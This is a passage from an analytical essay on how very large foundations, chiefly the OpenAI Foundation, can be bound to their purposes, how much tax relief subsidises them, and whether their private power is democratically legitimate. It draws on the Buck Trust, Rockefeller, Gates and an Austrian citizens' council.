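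A funder can commit money before a product exists. CGD listed products that philanthropists could promise to pay for if someone develops them, including broad-spectrum antiviral drugs at about $3.5 billion. The funder doesn't have to choose a laboratory in advance and pays nothing if everyone fails. But the money stays in the fund until a product works, so an outsider would need to see the contract to tell whether the promise is a serious commitment or an excuse to keep investing.

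Reich also doubted that donors could spend quickly and well without hiring many people. The Gates Foundation hoped to stay small but now employs one or two thousand people. A foundation can avoid some of this hiring by giving to organisations like Coefficient Giving, but it would hand them part of its power to choose recipients.

### Changing a purpose in court

The longer a fund lasts, the more likely its purpose is to stop making sense. A bequest to look after a town's carriage horses has little use once the town has no horses. American courts can then apply the doctrine of *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible") and send the money to a similar cause. In the usual version, a judge must find that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that the donor had a wider charitable intention. *United States v. 263.5 Acres of Land, more or less, Marin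 County*, a federal ruling on a Californian bequest, treats a donor's additional wish for a memorial as no obstacle if the main purpose was charitable.

The best-known test of how far courts will go in changing a foundation's purpose also comes from Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow, died there in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes "in that county". The main asset was 69,156 shares in a small oil company. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987), the tax authorities valued them at about $170 each, or nearly $12 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the bequest worth $253 million. Marin was by then the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

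The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, also served four other counties with much greater needs. Its paper *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* reports that the foundation was giving far more to the Bay Area's richest county than to all the others combined. The foundation's rules included a "variance power" that let it change a donor's purpose without going to court, provided its distribution committee voted unanimously. In January 1984 the committee voted only four to two for a change, with one abstention, so the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the income elsewhere.

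The foundation argued that keeping so much money in such a rich place had become impracticable and inefficient, though it didn't claim that Marin had run out of good causes. The judge refused to hear evidence about greater needs in the other counties, which left the foundation trying to show that its own Marin grants had been inefficient. Its staff had spent years praising those grants, and the charities that had received them were furious. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew and resigned as trustee. In August 1986 the judge ruled that *cy pres* didn't apply, because Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

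Dale thought the foundation could have won only on appeal, because existing law didn't support its argument. Nobody appealed, so the case set no precedent for higher courts. It still shows that a judge may give little weight to the argument that money could do more good elsewhere. John Simon, a Yale law professor who had advised the foundation, called the rise in the shares a "posthumous surprise" and doubted that Buck would have wanted so much money to stay in one small county, but the judge disagreed.

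### What a purpose as broad as humanity allows

The settlement still gave part of the money a wider purpose. Buck's will required the money to be spent in Marin but didn't say that only Marin's residents could benefit. The settlement required 20% to 25% to go to one to three permanent projects based in the county but serving "all humankind". Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund* reported that 21 groups applied. One wanted $2 million a year to work for world peace, and another wanted $2.7 million a year to improve the quality of San Francisco Bay.

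The judge had to choose among them with very little guidance from the phrase "all humankind." The OpenAI Foundation's directors have similar freedom with far more money. Their mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity will probably never become impossible, so they may never need *cy pres*. They could move all the money intended for disease research to AI tutors for schools without asking a court, as long as they could explain how humanity would benefit. This makes the Foundation much better than the Buck Trust at responding to new needs, but it also means that the purpose will rarely stop the directors from doing what they want.

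Marin's residents kept their money partly because the county and a council of local charities went to court to defend it, each with its own lawyers. Humanity as a whole has no equivalent government to defend money pledged to it.

A foundation could combine a broad mission with narrower promises that expire. The OpenAI Foundation might promise half its grants to disease research for ten years and require an outside body to approve any earlier change by a two-thirds vote. The directors could still respond to an emergency if they persuaded that body, and one or two opponents couldn't block the change as they did in San Francisco. A spending deadline would also help, because it is much easier to enforce than a broad purpose. A court can check whether $13.4 billion left the fund last year, but it may never be able to say whether a particular grant benefits humanity.

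## The tax subsidy for charitable giving

The public has a financial stake in how a foundation spends its money, because tax relief usually covers part of a large gift. In the United States, donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income and avoid capital gains tax on shares they give away. Charities pay little or no tax on their investment income.

### A gift of $100 in shares

Suppose a founder owns shares worth $100 that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them, she pays federal capital gains tax of 23.8% and keeps $76.20. If she gives them to a charity, nobody pays that tax, and the charity can sell the shares and keep the full $100. She can also deduct $100 from her other income, which lowers her income tax by $35. The gift therefore costs her $41.20, and the government loses the other $58.80 in tax revenue.

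The $35 reflects a limit that took effect in 2026. The top rate of income tax is 37%, so a $100 deduction used to save people in the top bracket $37. *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that they now lose 2/37 of the deductions they list on their tax returns. The founder's $100 deduction shrinks to about $94.59, and 37% of that is $35.

The cost to the public also depends on what she would otherwise have done with the shares. Many founders never sell most of theirs. If an owner dies still holding shares, no one pays capital gains tax on their increase in value up to that point, but the estate owes 40% on everything above an exemption of $15 million. The table assumes that the founder's estate is well above the exemption, that the share price doesn't change, and that she leaves her $35 tax saving to her heirs unless she would have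 spent the money.

| What she would have done without the gift | Cost to her or her heirs | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the shares and spent the money | $41.20 | $58.80 |
| Sold the shares and left the money to her heirs | $24.72 | $75.28 |
| Kept the shares and left them to her heirs | $39.00 | $61.00 |

If she left the shares to charity in her will, her heirs would give up $60 and the public $40.

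The tax subsidy covers a smaller share of very large gifts because the law limits deductions to a share of the donor's income. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026), a donor who gives appreciated shares to a public charity can deduct up to 30% of her income each year and carry any unused deduction forward for five years. If she earns $10 million a year and gives $1 billion of shares, she can deduct at most $18 million over six years, which saves her about $6 million. She also avoids up to $238 million of capital gains tax. The public would pay about 24% of this gift, almost entirely through the untaxed gain.

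### Why a stock-market listing matters

A founder who gives shares to her own private foundation can usually deduct only what she paid for them, which may be almost nothing. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Value Reduction Rules for a Contribution of Property Under IRC Sec. 170(e)(1)* explains that the main exception is for shares with readily available prices on an established securities market. The donor can deduct the full market value of these shares as long as she and her family have given no more than 10% of the company, a limit that ThinkAdvisor's *What value of property contributed to charity can be taken into account* (2024) also describes.

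| Recipient | Deduction based on | Yearly limit, as a share of income | Public cost of the $100 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity or donor-advised fund | Market value | 30% | $58.80 |
| Private foundation, listed shares | Market value | 20% | $58.80 |
| Private foundation, unlisted shares | Cost | 20% | $23.80 |

The last column compares the gift with selling the shares and spending the money, and assumes that the founder has enough income to use the whole deduction.

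The rule is strict. In 1994, John Todd gave 6,350 shares in a small bank to his own foundation. He claimed a deduction of $553,847 for the shares, which had cost him $33,338, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A securities firm matched buyers with sellers and quoted a price on request, but the shares didn't trade on an established market. The IRS cut his deduction to $33,338, and the Tax Court agreed.

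Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 therefore made private foundations more attractive to its founders. The founders can't yet sell most of their shares, which may complicate an early gift, because the IRS has had to rule on whether particular restricted shares qualify for the exception. A donor-advised fund avoids this problem. Gifts to it count as gifts to a public charity, so the donor can deduct the market value of unlisted shares.

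Someone still has to value unlisted shares, and a higher estimate saves the donor more tax. Colinvaux (2013) argued in *Charitable Contributions of Property* that deductions at market value had never worked well and had required numerous exceptions. By his figures, Americans gave nearly $46 billion of property a year, about a quarter of all charitable deductions.

### What the public gives the OpenAI Foundation

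The main tax subsidy for the OpenAI Foundation is that it can sell its shares without paying tax on the gain. Its $167 billion in wealth came from the restructuring, and no founder claimed a deduction for that amount. Early donors to the nonprofit may have deducted their gifts, but these were tiny in comparison.

The next table shows the tax it would owe at different rates if it sold all its assets for $167 billion, having paid almost nothing for them.

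| Tax rate | Who faces that rate | Tax on $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A public charity such as the OpenAI Foundation | $0 |
| 1.39% | A private foundation | $2.3 billion |
| 8% | The private universities with the largest endowments per student | $13.4 billion |
| 10% | Foundations with over $5 billion, under a 2025 House proposal that didn't become law | $16.7 billion |
| 21% | An ordinary company | $35.1 billion |

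At the ordinary corporate tax rate, the public would contribute about $35 billion, or 21% of the total. The public would lose this money gradually, because a taxable owner would owe nothing until it sold its shares. If the Foundation sold $13.4 billion of shares a year to spend everything over 20 years, it would avoid about $2.8 billion in tax each year.

The Congressional Research Service puts federal charity subsidies at $78 billion for fiscal 2026. That figure leaves out the tax exemption for charities' investment income, because Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation doesn't count it as a subsidy. The Research Service estimated the exemption's value separately by applying the 21% corporate tax rate to charities' investment income. It got $38 billion for 2021, when charities made large investment gains, but only $12 billion for 2022. The OpenAI Foundation alone could eventually avoid nearly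 as much tax as the whole sector did in 2021.

### Whether deductions raise giving

A deduction is easier to justify if it raises donations by more than it costs in tax. Economists treat it as a discount. A donor who deducts $1 of cash at 35% pays 65 cents, which they call the tax price of giving. The price elasticity measures how strongly donors respond. If it is 0.5, for example, a 10% rise in the price reduces giving by about 5%. (Studies usually report it as a negative number.)

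Suppose people would give $100 without any deduction, and the government then lets them deduct gifts at 35%.

| Elasticity | Giving with the deduction | Tax forgone | Extra giving per dollar of tax forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $124 | $43 | $0.55 |
| 1 | $154 | $54 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $237 | $83 | $1.65 |

An elasticity of 1 is therefore the usual benchmark. Below it, some of the lost tax leaves donors with more money for themselves.

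Early studies often found elasticities above 1, but they partly measured changes in when people gave. Congress announced in 1986 that tax rates would soon fall, so rich donors made gifts early while deductions were still worth more. Later researchers tried to separate these shifts in timing from lasting changes in giving. Randolph (1995) compared taxpayers' giving over ten years and found an elasticity of 0.51 when he gave more weight to large donors, but almost zero when he didn't. Auten and colleagues (2002) found 1.26 with data that included the 1986 reform. Bakija and McClelland (2002) used a similar method but accounted for people anticipating tax changes, and found 0.64.

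Bakija and Heim (2011) estimated an elasticity of 1.16 by comparing people in states with different tax rates, and 0.35 using federal rates. They preferred the state estimate because it compares people with similar incomes who face different taxes. After reviewing these studies, the Congressional Research Service chose an elasticity of about 0.5.

A 2017 tax law provided a better test by removing the federal incentive to give for roughly 20% of income-tax payers. *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving* (Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2024) found that the law reduced donations by about $20 billion a year. It estimated an elasticity of 0.6 for the average donor and more than 2 for the donors expected to respond most. At the optimistic end, Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* combined 52 studies and found $1.30 of extra giving for every $1 of tax benefit.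 The Roundtable represents donors. The studies it combined go back to 1975, so some probably have the timing problem.

The results for ordinary donors may not apply to AI founders. Meer and Priday found in *Tax Prices and Charitable Giving* that households that always itemize their deductions respond less to tax incentives than those that itemize only in some years, and billionaires nearly always itemize. For people earning over $1 million, one version of Bakija and Heim's analysis gave an elasticity of 1.71, but their 2008 estimate was about 0.5 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bequests seem to respond more, with estimates mostly between 1.2 and 3, so the estate tax deduction may produce more giving per dollar of lost tax revenue.

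If Anthropic's founders would keep their pledges without tax relief, the relief won't increase what charities receive. The pledges are valued at $112 billion, so avoiding capital gains tax alone could be worth nearly $27 billion.

### When a subsidy is worthwhile

Even a deduction that raises giving by less than it costs the government could be better than the alternatives. In *The Optimal Treatment of Tax Expenditures* (2004), the economist Emmanuel Saez modelled a government that sets a tax on earnings and a subsidy for gifts, and can also fund the same causes directly. People in the model enjoy giving, and their gifts also benefit everyone else. The best subsidy is larger if donors respond strongly to it, if their gifts do more good for others, or if donors would give less once the government started funding their causes.

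When government spending leads donors to give less, economists call the effect crowding out. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, so $1 of tax relief brings in 55 cents of extra giving. If the government spent the dollar directly and donors cut their gifts by 30 cents in response, the cause would gain 70 cents, so direct spending would be better. If they cut their gifts by 60 cents, the cause would gain only 40 cents, and the deduction would be better. The deduction also leaves the other 45 cents with donors, but a government that cares most about poorer people will put little value on that money if the donors are rich.

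In most of Saez's simulations, the best subsidy was lower than the tax rate on earnings. A full deduction makes the subsidy equal to that tax rate, and the founder's gift of shares gets an even larger subsidy, $58.80 per $100. The model assumes that a gift benefits the public as soon as the donor makes it, although the money may stay in a foundation for decades.

Kaplow, in *Optimal Income Taxation and Charitable Giving*, rejects the elasticity benchmark. He argues that the government can recover the lost revenue by changing tax rates for people at the same income level, so the subsidy should be judged by how much the gifts benefit others. The argument holds in theory, but it depends on Congress making those changes. Congress would also struggle to recover the money from founders through income tax, because their wealth is mostly in unsold shares.

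### The fairness objection

Critics object that the deduction gives richer people more public money to direct. A cleaner in the 12% tax bracket who gives $100 in cash saves at most $12, using a new deduction for people who don't itemize. It covers up to $1,000 of gifts a year for a single person. The founder saves $58.80 when she gives $100 of shares, and she can give thousands of times as much. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, estimates that the top 1% of taxpayers will receive 63.5% of the benefit of charitable deductions in 2026, and the top 0.1% will receive 39.4%.

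Defenders reply that the deduction isn't a subsidy. On this view, usually associated with the legal scholar William Andrews, donors shouldn't owe tax on income they give to others. A doctor who earns $300,000 and gives away $50,000 keeps only $250,000, so the government should tax only that amount. *The Charitable Contributions Deduction* suggests that this argument about the meaning of income may hide a deeper disagreement about what to leave to charity and what to leave to government.

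The reply works well for the doctor but poorly for the founder. Suppose the founder has a salary of $100 and gives away shares that have gained $100. If income given away should be free of tax, leaving the gain untaxed is enough, because she has never paid tax on it. But she can also deduct $100 from her salary, which she spends on herself, subject to the income limits on the deduction. Andrews's argument could justify the $23.80 of capital gains relief but not the extra $35 from the deduction.

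### Other ways to subsidise giving

Congress could remove one of the two benefits. If it taxed the gain as though the founder had sold the shares but kept the deduction, the public cost of her $100 gift would fall from $58.80 to $35. If it instead let her deduct only what she paid for the shares, the public cost would fall to $23.80, and nobody would have to estimate the shares' market value.

A flat credit would give every donor the same discount. With a 25% credit in place of the deduction, the cleaner and the founder would each get $25 back on a $100 gift, as long as they owed at least that much tax. The founder would still avoid capital gains tax unless Congress changed that too. Brill and Choe (2018) estimated that this credit would cost $31.1 billion a year and raise giving by $23.3 billion, assuming an elasticity of 1. If the credit covered only gifts above $500 a year, or $1,000 for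 a couple, it would cost $15.4 billion and still raise giving by $20 billion. The minimum saves so much because the government would stop paying for gifts that people would make anyway, while most donors would still get the credit on any extra money they give.

Under Britain's Gift Aid, the government pays part of the subsidy directly to the charity. If a taxpayer gives £80, the charity claims £20 from the government and ends up with £100. Someone who pays income tax at 40% can claim back another £20, so richer donors still get a larger subsidy. Gift Aid covers only gifts of money, and gifts of shares qualify for separate reliefs.

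Under Italy's *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand") scheme, taxpayers can assign 0.5% of their income tax to an eligible charity, university or research body without giving up any more of their own money. A person who owes €5,000 directs €25, and one who owes €500,000 directs €2,500. A government that wanted people to have an equal say could give everyone the same amount to assign. If the $35 billion in tax that the OpenAI Foundation could avoid were divided equally, each American adult would have about $130 to direct.

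### What the public can ask for in return

Tax relief doesn't normally give the government a say in the recipient's decisions. The mortgage interest deduction, for example, doesn't let officials decide how homeowners run their households. But Congress can set conditions on tax relief, and it already expects charities to use their money for charitable purposes and publish basic accounts.

To keep their tax exemption, nonprofit hospitals must also show that they benefit the health of their communities, for instance by treating people who can't pay. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that in 2012 these benefits came to 7.63% of hospitals' expenses, while the tax exemption was worth 5.87%. After subtracting what for-profit hospitals provide anyway, the benefits fell to 5.71%, roughly what the exemption was worth. A similar test for the OpenAI Foundation would be whether its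 grants paid for work that companies and governments wouldn't have funded.

The public could also ask for faster spending. One proposal would require donor-advised funds to distribute gifts within five to seven years. Congress could apply a similar deadline to the money a large foundation receives from selling shares. If the OpenAI Foundation sold $13.4 billion of shares, the public would lose about $2.8 billion in tax but know that charities would receive the whole $13.4 billion within a few years. But the Foundation could put off the deadline by not selling, which would leave even more of its wealth tied to OpenAI. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum payout based on all the Foundation's assets.

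American taxpayers have a weaker case for demanding that the Foundation spend the money at home. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, and tax relief at the ordinary corporate tax rate would supply only about a fifth of its money. Federal law does favour domestic organisations, since donors usually can't deduct gifts made directly to foreign charities.

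## Democratic legitimacy: the case against and for private foundations

Some critics would object to large foundations even if they paid tax like everyone else, because a few unelected people would still make decisions that affect the public. Americans argued about this at length after 1910, when the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation.

### The fight over Rockefeller's charter

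Rockefeller's representatives wanted a federal charter because the foundation would work across the country and abroad. The first bill, *Bill S. 6888* (1910), dates from March of that year, when the government was suing to break up his company, Standard Oil. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history published by the Rockefeller Foundation, reports rumours that he would give $1 billion, more than the whole federal budget. The attorney general, George Wickersham, called the plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth" (quoted in NonProfit PRO).

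Much of this hostility was towards Rockefeller himself. HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015) describes him as one of the most hated men in America, and many people assumed he wanted to distract them from his business practices. But some opponents worried more broadly that the foundation would become powerful enough to counter the federal government.

Rockefeller's advisers tried to save the bill with concessions. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Beyond Charity* reports that they accepted amendments limiting the foundation's life and letting high public officials veto new trustees, though not appoint them. Congress still didn't pass the bill, and Rockefeller gave up after three years. He got a charter from New York State instead in May 1913, according to EBSCO. It contained neither concession, so it allowed less public control than the amended bill would have.

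The argument resumed after the Ludlow massacre of April 1914, when militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners in Colorado and about 20 people died. The Rockefeller family controlled the mining company, and the family's new foundation then hired the Canadian politician Mackenzie King to study industrial relations. King also advised Rockefeller's son on the strike. Frank Walsh, the Missouri lawyer who chaired a federal commission on labour disputes, thought huge foundations appeared to be "a menace to the welfare of society". John Haynes Holmes, a minister who helped found the NAACP, testified that the foundation's character must be "repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society". (Both remarks appear in a magazine interview with Rob Reich that Big Education Ape (2017) reposted.) The commission's staff wanted Congress to license large foundations, limit their size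 and inspect their books, but Congress did not act.

The fear that a foundation could rival the government looks weaker today, mainly because the government has grown so much. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would cover about nine days of federal spending. But the foundation could still dominate a single field. If it spent everything on disease research over 20 years, its $13.4 billion a year would be more than a quarter of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research.

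In 2025, California and Delaware accepted less from OpenAI than Rockefeller had offered. Their agreements with the company limit the overlap between the two boards, but they set no closing date for the Foundation and let its directors choose their own successors.

### Four objections to private power

The best-known modern version of Holmes's complaint is Reich's *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, which starts from the idea that people with power over public matters should answer to somebody. A company that makes bad shoes loses customers, and a mayor who neglects the roads may lose the next election. Trustees who waste a foundation's money have no customers or voters to lose, and grant seekers have good reason to flatter them. The donor's preferences can also bind the foundation forever, and the public helps to pay through tax relief. Reich concludes that foundations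 are plutocratic, because they give the rich more say than other citizens, and therefore need a special justification.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with how donors treat the people they help. Suppose the founder's fund in Marl offered every poor family $2,000 a year, but only for violin lessons. The families might be better off, but Saunders-Hastings would still call this paternalistic, because the founder has replaced the parents' judgment with her own on a matter that is theirs to decide. A donor can avoid much of this objection by giving cash or unrestricted grants, as the OpenAI Foundation has done with its community grants.

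Recipients can also refuse a foundation's money. NonProfit PRO notes that 20 of the 46 Pennsylvania local governments that Andrew Carnegie approached in the 1890s turned down his offer of matching funds for libraries. In 1925, the University of Wisconsin's regents voted to reject all money from private foundations, though they reversed the decision five years later. But a clinic that needs the money to pay its nurses can't realistically refuse it.

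In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Theodore Lechterman worries that donors take over decisions citizens should make together, as equals, such as how their society educates children or cares for the sick. If a donor pays for a town's schools and picks what they teach, the residents lose that decision even if the donor chooses what they would have chosen. A foundation therefore can't fully answer Lechterman by pointing to good results.

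Chiara Cordelli questions whether the money is the donor's to give. In her chapter of *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* (2016), she argues that many rich people have gained from unjust arrangements, such as taxes too low to pay for decent public services, so part of their wealth is closer to a debt than to money they can give away. Someone who owes a plumber $500 can't settle the bill by giving $500 to the opera. On Cordelli's view, a donor who owes money to citizens without decent public services has little more freedom to choose where it goes.

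A similar argument about AI has become common. The sociologist Manuel Pastor told the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory panel the company convened, that AI wouldn't exist without shared access to the whole of human knowledge. People at one of the commission's meetings asked whether some of the money made from data could go back to the people it came from. But it is hard to work out who is owed what. Novelists and teachers also profit from shared knowledge, and we don't usually think they owe humanity most of their earnings. If AI companies owe a debt to everyone whose writing trained their models, equal payments to those people would probably settle it better than grants for Alzheimer's research, however useful the research is.

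### Pluralism and neglected causes

Defenders of foundations reply that a democracy needs more than one source of money for public purposes. Sandra Day O'Connor, a former Supreme Court justice and Rockefeller Foundation trustee, argues in her foreword to the foundation's history that the variety of American philanthropy safeguards freedom because many different groups can test their own ideas. For example, a museum or legal charity that offends the governor can look for another funder.

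This is especially important for people whom the majority treats badly. When Julius Rosenwald helped build schools for Black children, Southern states kept most Black adults from voting and spent far less on their children than on white children. A rule that left education entirely to elected officials would have made those children worse off. Lechterman's argument is more persuasive where everyone affected can vote, but most of the people the OpenAI Foundation is meant to benefit can't vote in the United States.

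Pluralism is a better defence of many foundations than of one very large one. Philanthropy Daily cites Reich's figures showing that the United States had about 200 foundations with combined assets of less than $1 billion in 1930, and more than 100,000 with about $800 billion in 2013. The OpenAI Foundation now has about a fifth of that 2013 total, before adjusting for inflation. The article argues that foundations are legitimate in themselves but lose their legitimacy beyond a certain size. That limit is hard to identify. But if one funder supports most of the researchers in a field, those it turns down can't easily go elsewhere, and they lose the main benefit of having several funders.

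### Foundations as experimenters

Reich himself defends foundations mostly for their ability to run social experiments, a role that Stanford PACS's summary of his book *Just Giving* calls "discovery". A company won't pay for a social experiment if it can't sell the results. A politician who faces an election in two years won't want one that may take 15 years and fail. Trustees can try one because nobody can vote them out. If the experiment works, the public can decide whether the government should adopt it. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, allows only that such benefits may somewhat reduce the harm plutocratic institutions do.

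The Gates Foundation ran one of the most expensive experiments of this kind. Starting in 2009, three American school districts and four charter school networks scored their teachers on classroom observations and students' progress, and were meant to use the scores in hiring, training, pay and dismissal. The foundation hoped that more low-income minority students would finish high school and go to college. It asked two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research, to find out whether the plan worked.

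*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) found that by 2014–15 student achievement and dropout rates were, with minor exceptions, not dramatically better than at similar schools outside the program. Most sites rated only 1% or 2% of their teachers as ineffective. Those teachers became more likely to leave, but effective teachers were no more likely to stay. High school students did better in English in Pittsburgh and the charter networks, while younger students in the charter networks did worse in mathematics.

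*Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, an updated summary (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), puts the program's cost at $597 million. The Gates Foundation paid $237 million of this. Most of the other $360 million came from the schools' own budgets, federal grants and local sources. Reich argues that trustees can take risks that governments won't, but here the public seems to have carried most of the financial risk.

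Governments also acted before the results were in. Chalkbeat's *The Gates Foundation bet big on teacher evaluation* reports that research and advocacy backed by the foundation had helped shape new evaluation laws across the country. Three of the four states in the study introduced their own teacher evaluations with consequences while it was running. This made the experiment less informative, because the comparison schools were changing in the same direction. It also meant millions of children went through the reform before anyone knew whether it worked.

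The foundation deserves credit for funding a study that made it look bad. Bill Gates had already announced that the foundation would stop investing directly in teacher evaluation, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy*. Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?* argues that the study's real value lies in its many lessons about carrying out such reforms. The school boards could also have refused the grants, which gave local voters some protection.

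An earlier campaign against hookworm, a parasite that causes anaemia, fits Reich's argument much better. Rockefeller committed $1 million to it before his foundation existed, as InfluenceWatch notes. Surveys found the parasite in about 40% of school-age children in the American South. Teams working with state health boards treated hundreds of thousands of people and taught them how to avoid reinfection. The economist Hoyt Bleakley found in 2007 that school attendance and literacy later rose most in the worst-affected areas, and that children there went on to earn more. David Roodman reanalysed the evidence and was more sceptical, because those areas had been catching up before the campaign. The benefit to the people treated is much less doubtful. The treatment was cheap, doctors could check with a microscope whether it had worked, and local governments could see the results before they paid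 for permanent health departments.

These two cases suggest that experiments can justify only part of a very large fortune, though two cases can't show how often foundations' experiments succeed. Each year, the OpenAI Foundation could spend $13.4 billion, 56 times the Gates Foundation's entire contribution to the teaching program. It would soon run out of promising things to test, and most of its money would go towards delivering treatments and services that already work. Elected governments do that too, so a trustee's freedom from elections is much less of an advantage.

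### Austria's council of 50

A donor who accepts these objections could let members of the public choose the recipients. Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF, did this in 2024 with €25 million, most of the fortune she had inherited from her grandmother. Austria has no inheritance tax. Engelhorn said that if politicians wouldn't redistribute her wealth, she would have to do it herself, according to EMEA Tribune. She called the project the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or "good council for redistribution". *Rückverteilung* literally means "distributing back", which is close to Cordelli's idea of repayment.

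In January, Engelhorn sent invitations to 10,000 Austrian residents. The research group Foresight then picked 50 people from various backgrounds, according to The News International's *Group of Austrians picks 77 charities for fortune of heiress*. They met over six weekends and took advice from experts, Artdaily reported. Each member received €1,200 a weekend, which would come to €360,000 for all 50, or about 1.4% of the money they gave away. Engelhorn had no veto, but the money would have gone back to her if the council had not reached a widely supported decision.

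The council chose 77 organisations working on poverty, housing, health, education, integration and the environment. The Local's *Austrian heiress’s €25 million giveaway finalised* reports that the grants ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million, spread over a couple of years, with the largest going to a nature conservation society. The recipients included a charity for homeless people, according to Paternoster's *Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will get her €25-million fortune* (2024). Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) reports 80 projects.

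Conservatives could reasonably complain about the list. TimesLIVE's *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (2024) notes that it included prominent left-wing organisations. Charities that work on poverty and climate change often lean left, so this doesn't prove that the council was unrepresentative. But only people who answered the invitation could take part, and an invitation from a campaigner for wealth taxes probably appealed most to those who shared her politics. Expert advisers can also influence newcomers by choosing what to tell them. A later council could reduce these problems by keeping the donor's name off the invitations and letting members call their own experts.

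The council's power was real but limited. Engelhorn decided how much to give, when, and how the council would work. The members chose the recipients, but their role ended there, so they could not have stopped a payment two years later if a charity had misused the first one.

The council handed out about $26.8 million. To give away $13.4 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would need 500 such councils a year, with 25,000 members in total, though courts already find far more people than that for juries. A harder problem is that residents chosen at random can't be expected to know which laboratory has the best idea for an Alzheimer's drug. They could sensibly decide how much should go to medical research and how much to poor families, and leave the choice of laboratories to scientists. The foundation would also have to invite people from outside the United States, since a council of 50 chosen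 at random from the whole world would include only about two Americans.

### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025 OpenAI set up a commission to advise it, with four advisers and a convener, Daniel Zingale, who had worked for three California governors. The advisers were the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political adviser Jack Oliver and Robert Ross. The Decoder notes that Ross led the California Endowment, the larger of the two Blue Cross foundations, so he knew more than most people about turning a company's wealth into charity.

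Over three months, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, which it said represented over 7 million Americans. That figure is the organisations' reach, and few of the 7 million can have known that someone was speaking for them. The Commission's members toured California communities and took comments online. Newsday reported that they questioned OpenAI's senior researchers but avoided contact with Sam Altman to protect their independence. The Commission acknowledged that some communities distrusted its process because earlier consultations had included them only for show.

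Its report made ten recommendations, including a binding charter of values, an independent board with strong conflict-of-interest rules, an emergency fund for struggling community groups, term limits for grantmaking staff, and a rule that a human must always lead the nonprofit. Elsewhere, the report proposed regional hubs where local institutions would help set funding priorities, and a public report card, written by independent authors, on how well OpenAI and its rivals were keeping their promises.

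The Commission was vaguer about who should make the final decisions. People at a meeting in Southern California had asked OpenAI to help communities "meaningfully govern" how it distributed resources. On accountability, the Commission recommended feedback loops, advisory structures and ways to express dissent. It did not recommend public seats on the board or a sum of money controlled by someone other than the board, so a board could follow the recommendation fully and still make every decision itself.

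The recommendations were not binding, and the board committed to none of them in its published reply. OpenAI thanked the Commission and promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership". The Commission had wanted people to be able to trace how their input changed decisions, or why it didn't. The board could have explained its response to each of the ten recommendations in a page or two.

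The emergency fund had the most visible result. The day after the report came out, OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* said the company was answering the Commission's call for immediate support. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the resulting People-First AI Fund in the first year. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* reports that outside experts helped review the applications, and Granted AI's *OpenAI's $50M People-First AI Fund* reports that members of the Commission did too. The Foundation's board had the final say. It also directed the last $9.5 million itself, mostly to health organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

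One commenter on Larks (2025), *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, called the grants the most "PR-optimized" list of donations they had ever seen, but also thought many of the charities did good work. Another was surprised that nothing went to charities in poorer countries. These were ineligible because OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) accepted only American charities doing work in America. The consultation that inspired the fund was also with Americans, although OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity.

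The 2026 round moved slightly closer to sharing decisions. The first round had excluded organisations that wanted to pass the money on to others, but OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) opened the fund to some community foundations and similar groups, which can choose local recipients within the fund's themes. This resembles the Commission's regional hubs on a small scale. The two rounds total $100 million, or 0.06% of the $167 billion.

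Other funders have begun using the language of public control. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million program from ten large philanthropies, offers funding for projects in which communities are "setting the agenda, not just informing it". The communities run the projects, but they still have to persuade the funders to pay for them.

People are deciding, rather than only being consulted, if their choice stands when the trustees disagree. The table applies this test to the OpenAI Foundation, assuming it spends its $167 billion over 20 years and gives a tenth of each year's money to councils like Austria's.

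| Arrangement | Who has a say | What they can do if the trustees disagree | Money they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's offer | High public officials | Block a new trustee | None directly |
| Guter Rat | Residents chosen partly by lot | Fund their own choices anyway | $1.34 billion a year |
| Nonprofit Commission | Five appointed members, after hearing from over 500 people | Criticise the decision in public | None |

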